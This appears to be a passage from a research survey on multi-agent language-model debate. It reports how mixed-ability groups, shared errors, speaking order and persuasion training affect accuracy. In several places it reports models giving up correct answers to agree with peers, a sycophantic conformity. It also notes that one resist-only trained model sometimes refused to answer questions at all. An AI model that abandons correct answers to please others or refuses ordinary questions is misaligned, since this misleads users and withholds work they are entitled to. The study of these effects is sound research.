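The theorem's condition fails for the strong agent in a mixed group, because its peers believe in the correct answer less than it does. Choi and colleagues don't work through such a pair in numbers, but their update rule is easy to extend. Leave out the agent's own answer for simplicity, and let q be the average belief of its n peers. Then

expected new belief = (Ap + nq) / (A + n)

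Take a strong agent with a belief of 0.9 and a weak one with a belief of 0.5, each with a total count of 4. After one exchange, the expected beliefs are

strong agent: (4 × 0.9 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.82

weak agent: (4 × 0.5 + 0.9) / 5 = 0.58

The strong agent has lost eight points and the weak one has gained eight, so their average stays at 0.70. If each agent also counts its own answer, as in the paper, their accuracies become 0.83 and 0.57, which still average 0.70.

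This agrees with the paper's general case, in which the group's belief is the sum of all agents' counts for the correct answer divided by the sum of all their counts. The expected value of this belief stays constant if every agent has the same total count and reads every other agent, as both agents do here.

Unequal totals change the result. If the weak agent has a total of 16, it is harder to move and rises only to 0.52, while the strong agent still falls to 0.82, so their average drops to 0.67. If the strong agent has the total of 16 instead, it falls only to 0.88 and the weak agent rises to 0.58, so the average climbs to 0.73. A mixed group therefore gains when its better member is harder to move, even if the agents don't weigh arguments.

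In all these cases, an agent's expected new belief lies between its old belief and that of its peers. Averaging can therefore lower the strong agent's belief, but not both agents' beliefs on the same question. Both can fall only if wrong arguments persuade more than sound ones. In the first example, wrong arguments would have to lower the weak agent's belief by more than the eight points it gains from averaging.

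Stubbornness can have the same effect over a whole test. Suppose one agent has a belief of 0.9 with a total of 1 on the first question and a belief of 0.3 with a total of 9 on the second, while its partner has the reverse. Each agent's average belief falls from 0.6 to 0.48 after the exchange, because each holds on to its error and gives up its correct answer. A fall in the strong agent's accuracy alone therefore needs no special explanation. If both agents' accuracy falls, as can happen in the mixed groups of later experiments, then either errors are more persuasive than correct answers or agents defend errors more firmly.

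### Errors that similar models share

Errors in the counting model come from random draws, but language models trained on similar data can also share a systematic mistake. Estornell and Liu (2024) built a model of debate around this possibility in *Multi-LLM Debate*. They assume a hidden "concept" behind every question, which in the venue problem would be a particular reading of the prices. An agent infers the likely concept from the question and its peers' responses, then answers accordingly.

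Each response multiplies the odds of one concept over another by how much more likely the response is under the first. Suppose the question alone leads an agent to favour the reading that includes food by 9 to 1, and a solution without food is twice as likely under the other reading. After three such solutions, the odds are 9 to 8. After a fourth, they are 9 to 16, and the agent favours the misreading. This calculation treats each solution as independent evidence, but if the peers are copies of one model with the same blind spot, four solutions provide little more evidence than one.

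Estornell and Liu prove three results about this process. When all agents are identical, the chance that a round changes the concept they find most likely shrinks towards zero as the group grows. As more responses point to the same concept, that concept eventually determines the next response, regardless of the other responses or the question. The group's expected accuracy at the end is lower when more agents share a misconception. The first two results describe groups that grow without limit, so they don't show how strong the effect is among three or six agents.

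In one experiment, researchers varied how many of eleven responses argued for a particular answer, then asked a model the question. The more responses supported the answer, the more likely the model was to repeat it. Debate also helped less when the opening responses were similar, except on arithmetic, where the researchers' measure of similarity worked poorly.

One of their transcripts shows a shared misconception. When asked about the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads", several models connected it with West Virginia but treated West Virginia and Virginia as the same place. They all gave the same wrong answer, so none could correct the others.

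Shared errors are common even among different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that nearly all pairs agreed more often than chance when both were wrong. Pairs with the same developer or architecture agreed more, and so did pairs of more accurate models, so choosing stronger agents may make a group less varied. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those correct answers will have been lucky guesses, but the vote often rejected a correct answer that at least one model had given.

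*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations are hard to interpret because an event that nobody could have foreseen produces the same error in every sensible forecaster, even if they share no bias.

Estornell and Liu propose three changes to the messages that agents read. Quality pruning keeps the responses most similar to the question, and diversity pruning keeps those that differ most from each other. Misconception refutation asks a model to list the errors in a response and then correct it with as few changes as possible. Applied together, in that order, they usually improved on standard debate. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, for six copies of a model over ten rounds:

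| Model and benchmark | One agent alone | Standard debate | Diversity pruning only | Refutation only | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 73 | 74 | 72 | 75 | 79 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 66 | 65 | 58 | 66 | 66 |
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 53 | 88 | 85 | 92 | 93 |
| Llama-3, arithmetic | 25 | 33 | 32 | 49 | 48 |

Diversity pruning alone often made results worse, because a response can differ from the rest just because it is bad. On arithmetic, refutation alone did about as well as the full combination, and it is the only one of the three changes that checks whether the solution is right. Quality pruning wouldn't remove B's solution to the venue problem, because that solution stays close to the wording of the question. The comparison also doesn't include a majority vote, and refutation needs extra model calls for every response, so it is unclear how much of the gain would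 remain at an equal compute budget.

### What the models leave out

Neither model includes agents that check the arguments they read. In the counting model, a correct derivation and a lucky guess count equally, because the update records only how often an answer appears, not whether it is correct (*When Debate Helps*, 2026). In Estornell and Liu's model, a response can suggest a way to read the question, but an agent can't work through the response's steps to find an error. Real agents sometimes do, which would explain why Yang and colleagues' four-agent groups often adopted a correct answer that only one agent had at first.

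Simple averaging describes some exchanges well. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), five identical agents with different opening stances changed their opinions almost exactly as a classical averaging rule predicts, especially when the model was DeepSeek V3. But the agents were exchanging opinions, which they can't check against a right answer.

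On diagnosis questions, averaging did much worse. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, note that if agents only average, no agent's belief can rise above the highest starting belief. In their debates, beliefs often rose above that limit, especially with Llama-3.1-70B. They explain this with an "anchor", a belief of the agent's own that it keeps being drawn back towards, whatever its neighbour says. With anchors estimated from earlier debates, they accounted for 44% of the variation in Llama's changes of belief in new debates, compared with about 5% for averaging. For gpt-oss-20b, averaging predicted better than anchors but still accounted for only 13%. The experiment covered ten cases, and the beliefs were the models' self-reported probabilities.

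Liu and colleagues add the missing judgment to the counting model directly. After reading its peers, an agent also adds a "private critique" to its counts, which represents its own assessment of what it has read. Let δ be the amount by which the critique favours the correct answer beyond the agent's present belief, and C the total that the agent adds to its counts in that round. Under the same condition as before,

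expected new belief = p + δ / (A + C)

When δ is zero, this reduces to the original theorem. If δ is positive, debate improves the agents, though each round adds less than the last because the counts keep growing. If δ is negative, debate makes the agents worse, even if they are identical. Liu and colleagues tried to raise δ by training models on pairs of conflicting solutions and rewarding correct final answers, and report that this consistently improved debate on mathematics. For a model without this training, the sign of δ depends on how the model responds to good and bad arguments, which the formula can't predict.

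Debate seems to make some models less accurate. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the accuracy of groups of ten copies of Ministral-3-8B fell from 27.7% to 18.3% on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, and recovered only to 20.7% in the third round. The researchers looked at 100 questions that the copies got right when they revised alone but wrong when they debated. In 96 of the 100, at least one debater had the correct answer in the first round, and in 56, most debaters did.

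## Debates between models of unequal ability

In the counting model, a strong agent loses some accuracy when it debates weaker peers. Wynn and colleagues ran debates with three small language models of unequal ability: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. Alone, GPT-4o-mini answered 82.6% of MMLU questions correctly, Llama 55.6% and Mistral 34.0%. The models ranked in the same order on GSM8K (93.2%, 76.4% and 34.2%) and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge (74.8%, 57.0% and 41.6%).

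Counting repeats, three models can form ten different groups of three, and the researchers tested all ten. Each group answered 100 randomly chosen questions from each test, debated for two rounds and then voted. The researchers repeated this with five random seeds and compared the final vote with a vote on the same group's round 0 answers. These are the accuracies before and after debate, in percent, for eight of the groups:

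| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
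| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |

Debate lowered the scores of all ten groups on CommonsenseQA and of seven on MMLU, but it raised the scores of six on GSM8K.

Many of these changes are small compared with their uncertainty, since each score has a standard error of roughly one to four points. If the two scores in each pair are independent, only seven of the 30 changes exceed twice their combined standard error. Two are gains on GSM8K, by GPT with two Llamas and by the group with one of each model. The other five are losses, all in groups that include Mistral. The three-point gain on MMLU by GPT with two Llamas is well within the error.

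None of the CommonsenseQA losses passes this test by itself. But all ten groups lost accuracy, and if debate made no difference, that would happen only about once in 1,000 tries, as often as ten coin tosses all come up tails. The groups share models, so their results aren't independent, but the pattern is still hard to attribute to chance.

The paper stresses that accuracy can fall even when strong agents outnumber weak ones. The best evidence is the group of two Llamas and one Mistral, which lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points on every test. However, a group of three Llamas lost 3.4 to 4.4 points with no weaker agent present, so around half of the mixed group's loss might have happened without Mistral. Accuracy in groups with two or three copies of GPT changed by at most 2.2 points in either direction, which is within the error.

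### Losses from voting and losses from the exchange

Wynn and colleagues also say that debate can give worse answers than a single agent working alone. For example, GPT-4o-mini alone scores 82.6% on MMLU, while a group of GPT-4o-mini and two Mistral models scores 58.8% after debate. The group scores only 65.8% when it votes before any exchange, so 16.8 points of the 23.8-point drop come from GPT voting with two much weaker models. The exchange accounts for the other 7.0 points.

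The same subtraction gives different results for other groups:

| Group | Test | GPT alone | Effect of voting | Effect of exchange | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT, two Mistral | MMLU | 82.6 | −16.8 | −7.0 | 58.8 |
| One GPT, two Mistral | GSM8K | 93.2 | −3.0 | −2.4 | 87.8 |
| One GPT, two Llama | MMLU | 82.6 | −17.6 | +3.0 | 68.0 |
| One GPT, two Llama | GSM8K | 93.2 | −4.8 | +4.4 | 92.8 |
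| One of each | MMLU | 82.6 | −24.8 | +5.6 | 63.4 |

All of these groups end up less accurate than GPT alone. In the last three rows, though, debate recovered some of the accuracy lost through voting, so comparing only GPT's own score with the final score would wrongly attribute the loss to debate.

On GSM8K, the vote among one GPT and two Mistral agents scored 90.2%. A correct majority requires at least one Mistral to be right. Each Mistral alone is right about 34% of the time, so this can happen on at most about 68% of questions. The group must therefore have been marked correct without a majority on about a fifth of the questions or more, presumably because all three answers differed and the tie went to GPT's.

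When ties go to the strong agent, debate can lower the group's score without changing that agent's answer. Suppose that in the venue problem GPT answers 10 and the two Mistrals answer 8 and 12. The tie goes to GPT, so the group is right. If the second Mistral then switches to 8, the two Mistrals outvote GPT and the group is wrong. Errors that spread from one weak agent to the other in this way may account for some of the seven points lost on MMLU. The accuracy table records only the group's vote, so it can't show how often GPT itself adopted a wrong answer from a Mistral.

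An experiment with larger teams also shows why the two losses should be measured separately. *The Cost of Consensus* tested a team of five Qwen2.5-7B and five Llama-3.1-8B agents, which scored 33.7% on GSM-Hard after debate. A team of ten Qwens scored 58.8%, and the paper calls the 25-point difference negative synergy. But the mixed team scored 35.0% when its agents reconsidered their answers without seeing each other's. The exchange therefore lowered the score by 1.3 points, and almost all of the deficit came from replacing half the Qwens with a weaker model. On MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult MMLU subjects, the exchange lowered the same team's score by 3.4 points.

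A team of Llamas and Ministrals gained 12 points from the exchange on GSM-Hard, reaching 62.0%, and lost 6.5 points on MMLU-Hard. Each result comes from a single run on 100 questions. Still, like the groups in Wynn and colleagues' experiment, these teams fared better from exchanging arithmetic than from exchanging answers to multiple-choice questions. A reader can check a step in arithmetic, while a false claim about the world may look as plausible as a true one.

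In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, too, the choice of members mattered more than the exchange between them. Teams of three strong small models scored 93.7%, teams of three middling ones 87.0% and teams of three weak ones 75.6%. Mixed teams fell in between, ordered by their members' strength. Voting with other models can still help, though. On knowledge questions, some weak and middling teams beat their own best member by ten points or more. This can happen when the members are close in accuracy and make different mistakes, which wasn't the case for GPT-4o-mini and two Mistrals.

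### Which agents give up a correct answer

Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual agents from one round to the next. Most agents that were wrong stayed wrong, and more answers changed from correct to incorrect than from incorrect to correct. These are counts rather than rates, so part of the imbalance may only reflect how many answers were correct before the change.

An agent was most likely to give up a correct answer when neither of its peers agreed with it, and less likely with each peer that agreed. The size of the effect varied with the model and the test. On GSM8K, GPT and Mistral gave up correct answers far less often than Llama did, so resistance didn't simply increase with ability.

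Disagreement may not fully explain these flips. An agent is more likely to be the only one with the right answer on a hard question, where its answer is less stable. It might have changed that answer if it had simply been asked again, and the experiment had no self-reflection control to rule this out.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) gives better evidence that the peers matter. It tested 23 models and found that they dropped correct answers more often as more peers asserted a wrong one. When all the peers agreed on one wrong MMLU option, models that dropped a correct answer switched to that option 83.6% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would match the peers' choice only about a third of the time. On SimpleQA, which has no answer options, models that dropped a correct answer switched to exactly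 what the peers had written 87.9% of the time.

Having allies seems to protect agents in some settings but not others. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), which used logic problems, agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time, whichever model they ran on. Agents facing a wrong majority varied much more by model, and the weaker models were more likely to go along with it.

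Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, found less stability. Their agents freely discussed the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. When all three agents began with the correct answer, the group's average score still fell in 34.8% of runs. The first error in those runs must therefore have come from an agent reconsidering a correct answer. That agent can then mislead the others.

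Harmful flips were also more common in the second round of Wynn and colleagues' debates than in the first, even though the agents that flip most easily had already done so. They conclude that agents that resist at first are less resistant to continued disagreement. But an agent may also face more opposition in the second round. If C switches from 10 to 8 in round 1, then A, which kept its answer of 10, faces two agents answering 8 in round 2 instead of one. A could then flip even if its resistance is the same as before.

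### Promising a payoff for correct answers

If agents flip because they prefer agreement to accuracy, giving them a reason to prefer accuracy should reduce harmful flips. Wynn and colleagues took this idea from political science. Survey respondents tend to answer factual questions in ways that favour their own party, and researchers found that paying them for correct answers shrinks this bias considerably.

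The researchers told each agent that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and instructed the agents to maximise their total payoff. The new debate prompt also no longer described the other agents' reasoning as "additional advice", and this change might have made the reasoning easier to reject.

The payoff prompt didn't significantly reduce harmful flips, regardless of how many peers agreed with the agent. In many cases, agents made more harmful flips with it than with the ordinary prompt.

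This counts against one version of the sycophancy explanation, in which an agent still has the right answer but gives the wrong one to be agreeable. If its peers have instead convinced Agent A that 8 is correct, it would answer 8 to earn the payoff, and a stronger incentive to be right might even make it give its peers' solutions more weight. That would fit the increase in harmful flips, though the experiment didn't test it.

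The result doesn't rule out sycophancy, however. Survey respondents received real money, whereas the agents only read a sentence about a payoff. Training can make a model so inclined to agree that a sentence in the prompt doesn't change its behavior. Wynn and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains the failures and that the model's ability, the task and social influence all play a part.

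### Larger and newer models

GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were small models even in 2025, and two rounds is a short debate. In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) tested larger models over four rounds of revision, mostly on difficult problems from MATH. They compared groups of two copies of one model and one of another with groups of three copies of the first model. Subtracting the change in the three-copy group removes the effect of ordinary revision, which Wynn and colleagues couldn't do for individual agents.

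Adding one weaker agent to two stronger ones had almost no net effect on the stronger agents' accuracy. In the three groups of this kind, their accuracy after the first exchange differed from the control by −0.1, +0.6 and +1.0 points. Wynn and colleagues saw similarly small changes in groups of two GPTs and one Mistral.

A small net effect can still involve many flips. Nilayam and colleagues also paired two copies of Gemma-3-12B with one Qwen-7B, which was 10.8 points less accurate, on 300 questions that require combining several facts. Qwen's presence raised Gemma's corrective rate by 9.7 points and its harmful rate by 9.3, so the weaker agent passed on both correct answers and errors. Because Gemma was initially right on a little under half of the questions, the two effects nearly cancelled, and its accuracy rose by only 1.2 points compared with the control.

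A strong agent is more exposed to flawed reasoning when it has two weaker peers. The table shows percent accuracy on the MATH problems. The third column gives the strong model's final accuracy when it revised its answers without the weaker models. GPT-OSS-120B is an open model from OpenAI.

| Strong agent | Two weaker peers | Strong agent without them | Strong agent with them | Weaker peers, before → after |
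|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Llama-3.1-70B | 80.8 | 77.3 | 44.3 → 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-4.1 | 80.6 | 77.7 | 75.9 → 81.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-4.1 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 77.1 → 82.2 |

The strong agent lost between 1 and 3.5 percentage points in each case, as expected from the counting model, while its peers gained more than it lost. GPT-OSS lost almost as much beside GPT-4.1 as beside Llama-70B, although GPT-4.1 was far more accurate. Beside GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS's accuracy first rose from 79.4% to 81.4% and fell only in later rounds, so a study that stopped after one exchange would have missed the loss. The steepest fall was in a much smaller model, Gemma-2B, which dropped from 61.0% to 49.0% on 100 GSM8K problems beside two copies of Llama-1B. This was a single run, and there was no matching run in which Gemma revised its answers without the Llama models.

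In the Llama-70B result, the effects of voting and exchange were almost the reverse of those for GPT-4o-mini with two Mistrals. GPT-OSS was right on about 80% of the problems, but a majority of the group was initially right on only 45.2%. After four rounds, a majority was right on 71.6%. Voting with two weaker models lowered accuracy by about 35 points, and the exchange recovered 26 of them.

The difference may depend on how well the weaker agents could use a correct solution. When a Llama-70B agent was wrong and GPT-OSS was right, the Llama agent was right after the first exchange 71.0% of the time. The rate was 17.9% for Llama-1B when it was paired with a correct Gemma-2B. Nilayam and colleagues found that the weaker agents' gain was close to this rate multiplied by the gap in accuracy between the two models. Llama-70B trailed GPT-OSS by 36.0 points, which predicts a gain of 25.6 points,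 and the observed gain was 28.2. For Llama-1B, the gap of 23.3 points predicts a gain of 4.2, and the observed gain was 5.0.

Some of this agreement follows from the arithmetic. If the stronger model is right on every question that the weaker one gets right, the gap equals the share of questions on which the stronger model can help, and the rate is the fraction of those questions on which the weaker model adopts the correct answer. The rule still worked on new pairs. Qwen-7B adopted correct answers at about the same rate from Gemma-3-12B and from GPT-OSS, and its gain rose from 7.9 to 16.9 points as the gap grew from 9.1 to 21.5 points. Mistral-7B may be closer to Llama-1B than to Llama-70B in its ability to use a correct solution, which would explain why two Mistrals gained so little from GPT-4o-mini.

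An agent that learns from a stronger peer can still make new errors. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) counted every change of answer by Llama-70B in the first exchange. When all three agents were Llamas, 12.3% of answers changed, and 89.1% of those changes ended in a wrong answer, including moves from one wrong answer to another. When GPT-OSS replaced one of the Llamas, 42.2% of answers changed, and only 35.2% of those changes ended in a wrong answer. As a share of all answers, changes to a wrong answer rose from 11.0% to 14.8%, while changes to the correct answer rose from 1.3% to 27.3%.

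GPT-5 seems to have been harder to mislead. In Tak and colleagues' card task, groups that mixed smaller models ended below their best member's starting score in 30% to 41% of runs, compared with 22% to 28% for groups of identical models. Part of this increase is expected, because the best member of a mixed group often starts with a higher score. When groups mixed GPT-5 with other models, 7.9% of 1,000 runs ended below the best member's starting score, and the researchers found no case in which an agent followed a majority to a worse answer. One GPT-5 brought groups of weaker Qwen models to between 94% and 97% accuracy.

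However, these puzzles were easy for GPT-5. Three copies were 98% accurate before they talked, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-5 would respond to weaker peers on questions near the limit of its ability. The group's accuracy also depended on GPT-5's peers, since a group of one GPT-5 and two copies of gpt-oss-20b reached only 86%.

Newer models may also revise less in general. In *The Cost of Consensus*, copies of Qwen3-8B that reasoned at length before answering changed 2.2% to 6.1% of their answers per round, while the other models changed 20% to 70%. Debate raised the Qwen3-8B copies' accuracy on MMLU-Hard from 86% to 90% and lowered it on GSM-Hard from 73% to 72%. The recent models in Qian's debates on opinion questions also rarely switched. Mixing models from different families changed the arguments they made but not how often they switched.

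## Pairs of strong and weak models: the effect of who speaks first

When two agents take turns, one has to respond to a disagreement before the other does, unlike in simultaneous debates such as those between groups of three in the previous section. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) found in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* that the order of turns can largely decide whether a pair performs like its stronger or weaker member.

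One experiment paired Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Alone, the 70B model answers about 73% of such questions correctly and the 8B model about 62%. Each model first answered without seeing the other's response. They then took turns until they agreed or had taken four turns in total, including the two opening answers. The pair was 8.7 percentage points less accurate when the 70B model went first than when the 8B model did, a gap equal to 82% of the difference between the two models' accuracies alone.

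A strong agent can do harm by going first because the agent that answers first here is also the first to read its partner's answer and revise its own. Suppose that in the venue problem the strong agent, A, answers 10 and the weak agent, B, wrongly answers 8. If A went first, A also takes the third turn. If A then adopts 8, the two agree and the discussion ends before B has reconsidered its answer. If B went first, B takes the third turn and may adopt 10, which ends the discussion before A has to respond to B's mistake.

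The order also mattered on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of commonsense reasoning. After the discussion, the two models averaged 78.5% when the 8B model went first and 73.2% when the 70B model did. Both models still improved when the 70B model went first, with the 70B model rising from 73.2% to 74.2% and the 8B model from 66.7% to 72.2%.

While generating training data, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues noticed that when the second speaker could see the first speaker's answer, it generally adopted it, even if it would have answered differently when asked separately. They therefore had both models answer alone first. They don't report how often this happened, but it suggests that without independent opening answers, the strong agent should go first, because it could otherwise adopt the weak agent's error before giving its own correct answer.

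### Training a model when to give way

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to make speaking order matter less through persuasion-balanced training, which trains the strong model to reject bad arguments and accept good ones.

The training data came from discussions between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. After each had answered a trivia question alone, they took turns trying to persuade each other. At each turn, the agent wrote alternative messages. When persuading, it wrote one that relied on logic, one that appealed to emotion and one that stressed its own expertise. When responding, it wrote one message after being told to accept its partner's view and another after being told to resist it. Every alternative started its own branch, so each question produced a tree of possible discussions. A branch ended when the agents agreed or after four turns.

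The researchers then scored each turn by the correct answers it contained or led to:

score of a turn = 1 if its answer is correct (otherwise 0) + the scores of all replies to it

Suppose A has correctly answered 10 and B argues for 8. If A gives in, its answer is wrong and the branch ends, so the turn scores 0. If A keeps its answer, the turn scores 1. If one of B's possible replies then accepts 10 and another insists on 8, those replies add 1 and 0, for a total of 2. The training data therefore mark A's refusal as the better response. The rule adds up scores, so it can also favour a long argument over quick agreement, which ends the branch and leaves no replies to score.

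The researchers then paired alternative responses to the same message and kept the pairs whose answers differed. Examples of justified resistance outnumbered examples of justified acceptance, so they discarded some of the resistance examples to balance the data. They trained models to imitate the better response in each pair, then used direct preference optimization, which makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. They also trained versions on resistance alone and on acceptance alone.

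The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B, in percent.

| Test | Untrained | Accept only | Resist only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts misinformation | 60.8 | 85.8 | 15.1 | 22.7 |
| Accuracy before "Are you sure?" | 73.1 | 65.2 | 43.9 | 73.2 |
| Accuracy after "Are you sure?" | 40.1 | 55.7 | 43.5 | 73.4 |
| Keeps a correct answer | 54.5 | 41.7 | 50.7 | 80.4 |
| Accepts a correction | 61.5 | 66.2 | 13.7 | 68.7 |

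In the misinformation test, an adversary gives logical-sounding arguments for a false answer over several rounds. In the "Are you sure?" test, the reply to the model's answer is "I don't think so. Are you sure?" This reply contains no argument, but it lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 33 points.

Both tests favour a model that never changes its answer, because it can't lose a correct one. The version trained only to resist did best on misinformation and lost just 0.4 points when challenged. But it was right only 43.9% of the time before the challenge, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions.

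The last two rows come from a balanced test. In half of its discussions, the model has a correct answer and its partner argues for a wrong one. In the other half, the roles are reversed. Training only on resistance lowered the 70B model's overall accuracy on this test from 58.0% to 32.2%, because the model accepted few corrections. It also didn't keep correct answers more often, although its results varied widely between training runs. The trade-off is clearer in the 8B model, where the share of correct answers it kept rose from 27.1% to 54.7%, but the share of corrections it accepted fell from 59.2% to 19.4%.

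A later study, *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), also combined examples of resistance and acceptance. It added a third type that rewards a correct answer before any persuasion begins, which might help prevent the loss of initial accuracy.

When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired the balanced 70B model with an untrained 8B model on trivia questions, average accuracy over both orders rose from 71.7% to 74.2%. The training hadn't entirely removed the problem, because the 70B model still ended 2.1 points below its solo accuracy when it went first. On StrategyQA, the training mainly raised accuracy in the worse order. The gap between the two orders shrank from 5.3 points to 0.8, but neither order beat the untrained pair's better one.

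The researchers could predict 95.9% of the trained 8B model's decisions to switch or keep its answer from two numbers, the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to its partner's. How confident either agent sounded made no significant difference. This protects the model from a partner that merely sounds confident, but the model will probably still switch to a wrong answer if it assigns that answer a higher probability than its own.

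### When only the first speaker answers alone

*When Order Matters*, by Duofeng Xu, Bryan Hooi and Dandan Qiao, tests debates in which agents don't give independent opening answers. Each group has one strong agent and two copies of a weaker model, and the strong agent speaks either first or last. The groups debated for four rounds and then voted. The experiment used ten combinations of models and 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. The weak models averaged 41.3% accuracy alone, and the strong ones 62.3%.

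The researchers measured influence on questions where the strong and weak models gave different answers alone and the group ended with one of those two answers. The strong agent's influence is the share of these questions on which the group chose its answer. On average, its influence was 79.8% when it spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last, a difference of 21.0 points. The group's accuracy was 68.8% and 66.4%, a difference of 2.3 points before rounding. The results by benchmark, in percent, were:

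| Benchmark | Influence, strong agent last | Influence, strong agent first | Accuracy, strong agent last | Accuracy, strong agent first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level, 285 fields) | 45.2 | 81.1 | 49.3 | 54.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 53.6 | 74.7 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 63.1 | 82.2 | 73.9 | 75.0 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 73.3 | 81.4 | 84.0 | 85.5 |

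On SuperGPQA, the two weak agents won more than half of the disagreements when they spoke first. On algebra problems, speaking order changed influence by only eight points, perhaps because calculations are easier to check. Accuracy was higher with the strong agent first in 30 of the 40 pairings of a model combination with a benchmark, equal in two and lower in eight.

Accuracy changed much less than influence. The influence measure covers about 45% of the questions, so a 21-point shift affects the final answer on only about nine questions in 100. On some of those nine, both sides would have been wrong, and on others the weak agents were presumably right.

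Even when the strong agent spoke last, the groups scored 4.1 points higher than the strong agent alone. The weak agents may have contributed useful ideas, but the prompts asked for very brief explanations, and the strong agent had four turns in the debate instead of one. The experiment had no self-reflection control, so it can't separate the effect of the weak agents' messages from that of the extra turns. The strong agent was always Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, and other strong models might be easier or harder to sway.

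The strong agent lost less influence by speaking last when its lead in ability was larger. Each additional point by which its solo accuracy exceeded the weak model's was associated with 0.9 points more influence when it spoke last. The researchers found no such pattern in the loss of accuracy.

One of their transcripts covers a question about what determines the standard dimensions of a key, the small metal part that locks a wheel or gear to a shaft. Alone, the strong model correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, two weak agents first chose the thickness of the key, and the strong agent immediately agreed. All three kept that answer to the end. No agent gave the correct answer during the debate, so the weak agents had nothing to correct them.

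An agent may be much harder to sway once it has given its own answer. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) compared simultaneous and sequential debate by having the same models judge who was at fault in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. In simultaneous debate, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet first judged independently and agreed on 66% of the disputes. GPT-4.1 then changed its verdict on only 3.1% of all disputes. When GPT-4.1 spoke after Claude without having judged the dispute first, the two agreed immediately nearly 90% of the time. GPT-4.1 must often have adopted a verdict that it would have disputed if it had already given its own.

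Claude, by contrast, showed no sign of simply following the first speaker. When it spoke second, it agreed with GPT-4.1 at once in only about 40% of disputes. DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely revised its verdicts in simultaneous debate and didn't tend to follow earlier speakers in sequential debate either. Independent opening answers are therefore likely to protect some models far more than others. Because these disputes have no correct verdict, the experiment measures how much models influence each other, but not whether that influence makes their verdicts worse.

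Early speakers had an advantage in other decisions without an answer key. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) gave agents roles such as consumer advocate, risk manager and regulator, and varied their speaking order. Across orders, the share of cases the group approved varied by 59 percentage points with a 3B Llama model and by at least 21 points with 70B and 72B models. The roles differed much less when each agent decided alone. In the two-sided debates of *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), the agent that spoke first won more often than chance, whichever side it argued.

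Speaking last is also an advantage if the last answer becomes the group's answer. *Everyone Contributes!* (2025) tested chains of three models in which the last one is mostly responsible for the result. In one version, where agents had limited access to earlier messages, the two chains ending with the smallest model scored 48% and 56% on MMLU, while the other four orders scored between 74% and 78%. On GSM8K, the same two chains scored 71% and 66%, while the others scored between 91% and 95%. When the smallest model goes last, no later agent or vote can correct its mistakes.

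### Making the strong agent less agreeable

Xu, Hooi and Qiao then kept the strong agent in last place and tried to restore its influence through prompts. They used two of the "Big Five" personality traits, agreeableness and extraversion. They told an agent with low agreeableness to challenge flaws in others' reasoning and keep its answer unless it met strong counter-evidence, and an agent with high agreeableness to accommodate others and lean towards compromise.

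The table shows the change, in percentage points, from the same debates without personality prompts.

| Agreeableness prompt | Strong agent's influence | Group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent low | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| Strong agent high | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Weak agents low | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Weak agents high | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| Strong agent low, weak agents high | +12.6 | +0.8 |

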